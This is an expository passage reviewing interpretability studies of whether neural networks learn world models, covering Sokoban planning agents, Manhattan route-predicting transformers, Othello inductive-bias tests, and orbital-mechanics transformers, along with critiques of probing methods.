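The Othello network represents the state of the board and uses that representation, but it has no goal to plan for. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that does have a goal. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error over 250 million steps, and its designers gave it no explicit model for predicting the results of its actions.

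Bush and colleagues probed for two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in one layer of the network. Probes that received the picture of the board instead did far worse, so the activations contained information that wasn't easy to read from the input. Across the whole board, the predicted directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move, the paths predicted its later moves better.

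They then tried to change the agent's plan. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they did the same with vectors from randomly initialised probes:

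| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors used as a control worked surprisingly often, but the trained probes did much better. This is good evidence that the agent has a plan and follows it.

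Having a plan doesn't show that a network models its environment, since a lookup table could also supply one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) therefore examines how a Sokoban network of the same design constructs its plan. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid out like the board, and 59 of them hold planned moves. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen planning channels lowered it by 41.3%.

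The weights between these channels extend a plan one square at a time. If the plan is to push a box right, they add activation to the next square to the right, where the box would end up. They also extend plans backwards from the targets. Obstacles add negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and allow another path to replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe these weights as part of a learned transition model, or dynamics in the terms used here. The network uses them to build the plan it acts on, so it has at least part of a used model like Joan's.

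The network's designers built some of the game's structure into it. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, and it applies the same weights at every square, so training didn't have to discover that the board is a grid or that pushes work the same way everywhere. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network with a different design and in one that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they say it is still unclear whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

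### Good directions from an incoherent map

A network that gives directions succeeded without a coherent model of its environment. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, another from random routes, and a third from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances.

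All three gave valid routes between new pairs of places at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. But Vafa and colleagues show that a system can make almost entirely legal moves without any information about its environment. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet all its choices are legal unless a column is full. The fraction of possible boards with no full column is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%.

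They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If the intersections or destinations differ, some continuations should be legal after one route but not after the other, and the network should tell them apart. The results were:

| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
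|---|---|---|
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same place: accepts the same continuations | 10% | 50% |
| Different places: separates the continuations | 20% | 100% |

The researchers also tried to draw a map from the routes produced by the network trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors alone don't explain this, because a map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

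The network trained on shortest routes also handled detours poorly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. Its training routes averaged about 40 symbols, so at the 1% rate roughly a third of its routes would have included a detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to make most of those routes invalid.

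The network trained on random routes performed much better, although its map was also incoherent. It still gave valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, and 74% with three quarters replaced. An incoherent map therefore doesn't always make a network fragile, and the kinds of route in the training data may matter more.

Probing alone would have been misleading here, because it identified the current intersection 91% of the time in a network that usually couldn't recover from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found something similar when they tested two Othello networks from the 2022 study. The network trained on random games passed their tests and handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games failed the tests and handled unexpected moves poorly. The two had looked similar in the earlier tests.

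### What a network assumes when it learns a new task

A network might have a good model of its environment that its original task doesn't bring out. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for such a model by teaching trained networks new tasks from a few examples. If a network has one, it should shape the network's inductive bias, which is how the network generalizes from those examples to cases it hasn't seen.

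For example, two Othello games can reach the same board by different sequences of moves. The researchers gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network briefly on a small sample of labelled games. If the network relies on the board, it should give both games the same label, even if the label is wrong. Over many datasets, they measured how consistently the network treated identical boards alike and how consistently it treated different boards differently. On both measures, 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

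A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for separating different boards after it had been trained to predict legal moves in Othello. A transformer without any previous Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same measures. Learning to predict legal moves hadn't given the network a useful bias towards the board.

Othello networks trained to report the whole board often got it wrong, but the boards they reported had the right set of legal moves. This fits Wentworth's point that a summary needs to keep only the distinctions that some task requires. A transformer can go back over the full list of moves at every turn, so it doesn't have to carry a complete board from one turn to the next.

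This doesn't contradict the earlier Othello interventions. A network may use an internal representation of the board when it predicts moves but rely on other features when it learns a new task. The networks also differed in skill, and the top predictions in the 2025 study were legal only about 90% of the time.

In a larger test, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Five different samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which depends on a mass, m₁, but not on distance. When the predictions came from a model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every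 time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of this failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a symbol. At the start of training, the network's codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear probe could recover positions from these codes only roughly. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents positions poorly is unlikely to represent gravity.

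Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors didn't build up. What the network learned then depended on how many past positions it received. With 100, linear probes recovered the shape of each planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly but the force less well, and with only two, the reverse was true.

The network with the longer memory made better predictions than the one that represented Newton's forces, so choosing the better predictor would not have identified the network that represented them. Fitting an ellipse, as Kepler did, is enough to predict an orbit.

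The evidence for Newton has a weakness, however, because it comes from probes. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are three successive positions, separated by a short time Δt, the force per unit of mass is approximately

(r₂ − 2r₁ + r₀) / Δt².

This is a weighted sum, and it is correct to within half a percent for a circular orbit of radius 1 with the study's settings. A linear probe could therefore find the force in any network that held the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, even if the network never calculated a force.

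### Is the model in the network or the probe?

The force example illustrates an objection that Richens and colleagues raise to probing. Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it may be unclear whether the model is in the network, in the probe or partly in each. Richens and colleagues' own procedure avoids this problem because it isn't given any right answers. Comparisons with untrained networks and raw inputs, as in the Othello and Sokoban studies, reduce the problem but don't remove it.

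Even an accurate probe can identify the wrong activations. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes gave weight to channels that only correlated with the plan. When they tried to change the agent's next action by altering its planned movements, they succeeded 21% of the time using the probes and 53% of the time altering the planning channels directly.

The researcher also has to decide which world model to look for. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) points out that different world models can produce exactly the same relationship between actions and outcomes. Suppose a lamp starts off and changes every time someone presses a switch. One model has two states, on and off, while another counts the presses and predicts that the lamp is on when the count is odd. Both predict the lamp perfectly, but a linear probe for "on" would fail in a network that stored only the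 count, because no weighted sum separates odd numbers from even ones. Researchers who infer a model from the policy also have to make this choice.

Richens and colleagues also argue that intervention tests risk circular reasoning. To pass one, an agent has to adapt its behaviour sensibly when someone changes what its activations represent. They consider this requirement close to assuming that the agent copes with changes to its environment, and by Richens and Everitt's theorem, an agent that copes with enough changes must already have a causal model.

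The objection would be serious for a proof that assumed sensible adaptation, but it is weaker against an experiment because the network can fail the test. In the Sokoban study, 44% of attempts to redirect a box by changing the first layer's activations failed. Such failures are hard to interpret because the network may not use the feature, or the researchers may have pushed the activations into a pattern that never occurs in normal play.

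Inspection can also find knowledge that Richens and colleagues' procedure misses because the network plans poorly. Taufeeque and colleagues studied a Sokoban network trained only on 10-by-10 boards. When they multiplied the weights that extend its plans by 1.4, it could hold longer paths steady, and it solved a 40-by-40 level. The network had already learned how pushes move boxes, but an observer who only watched it struggle on large boards could have concluded that it hadn't.
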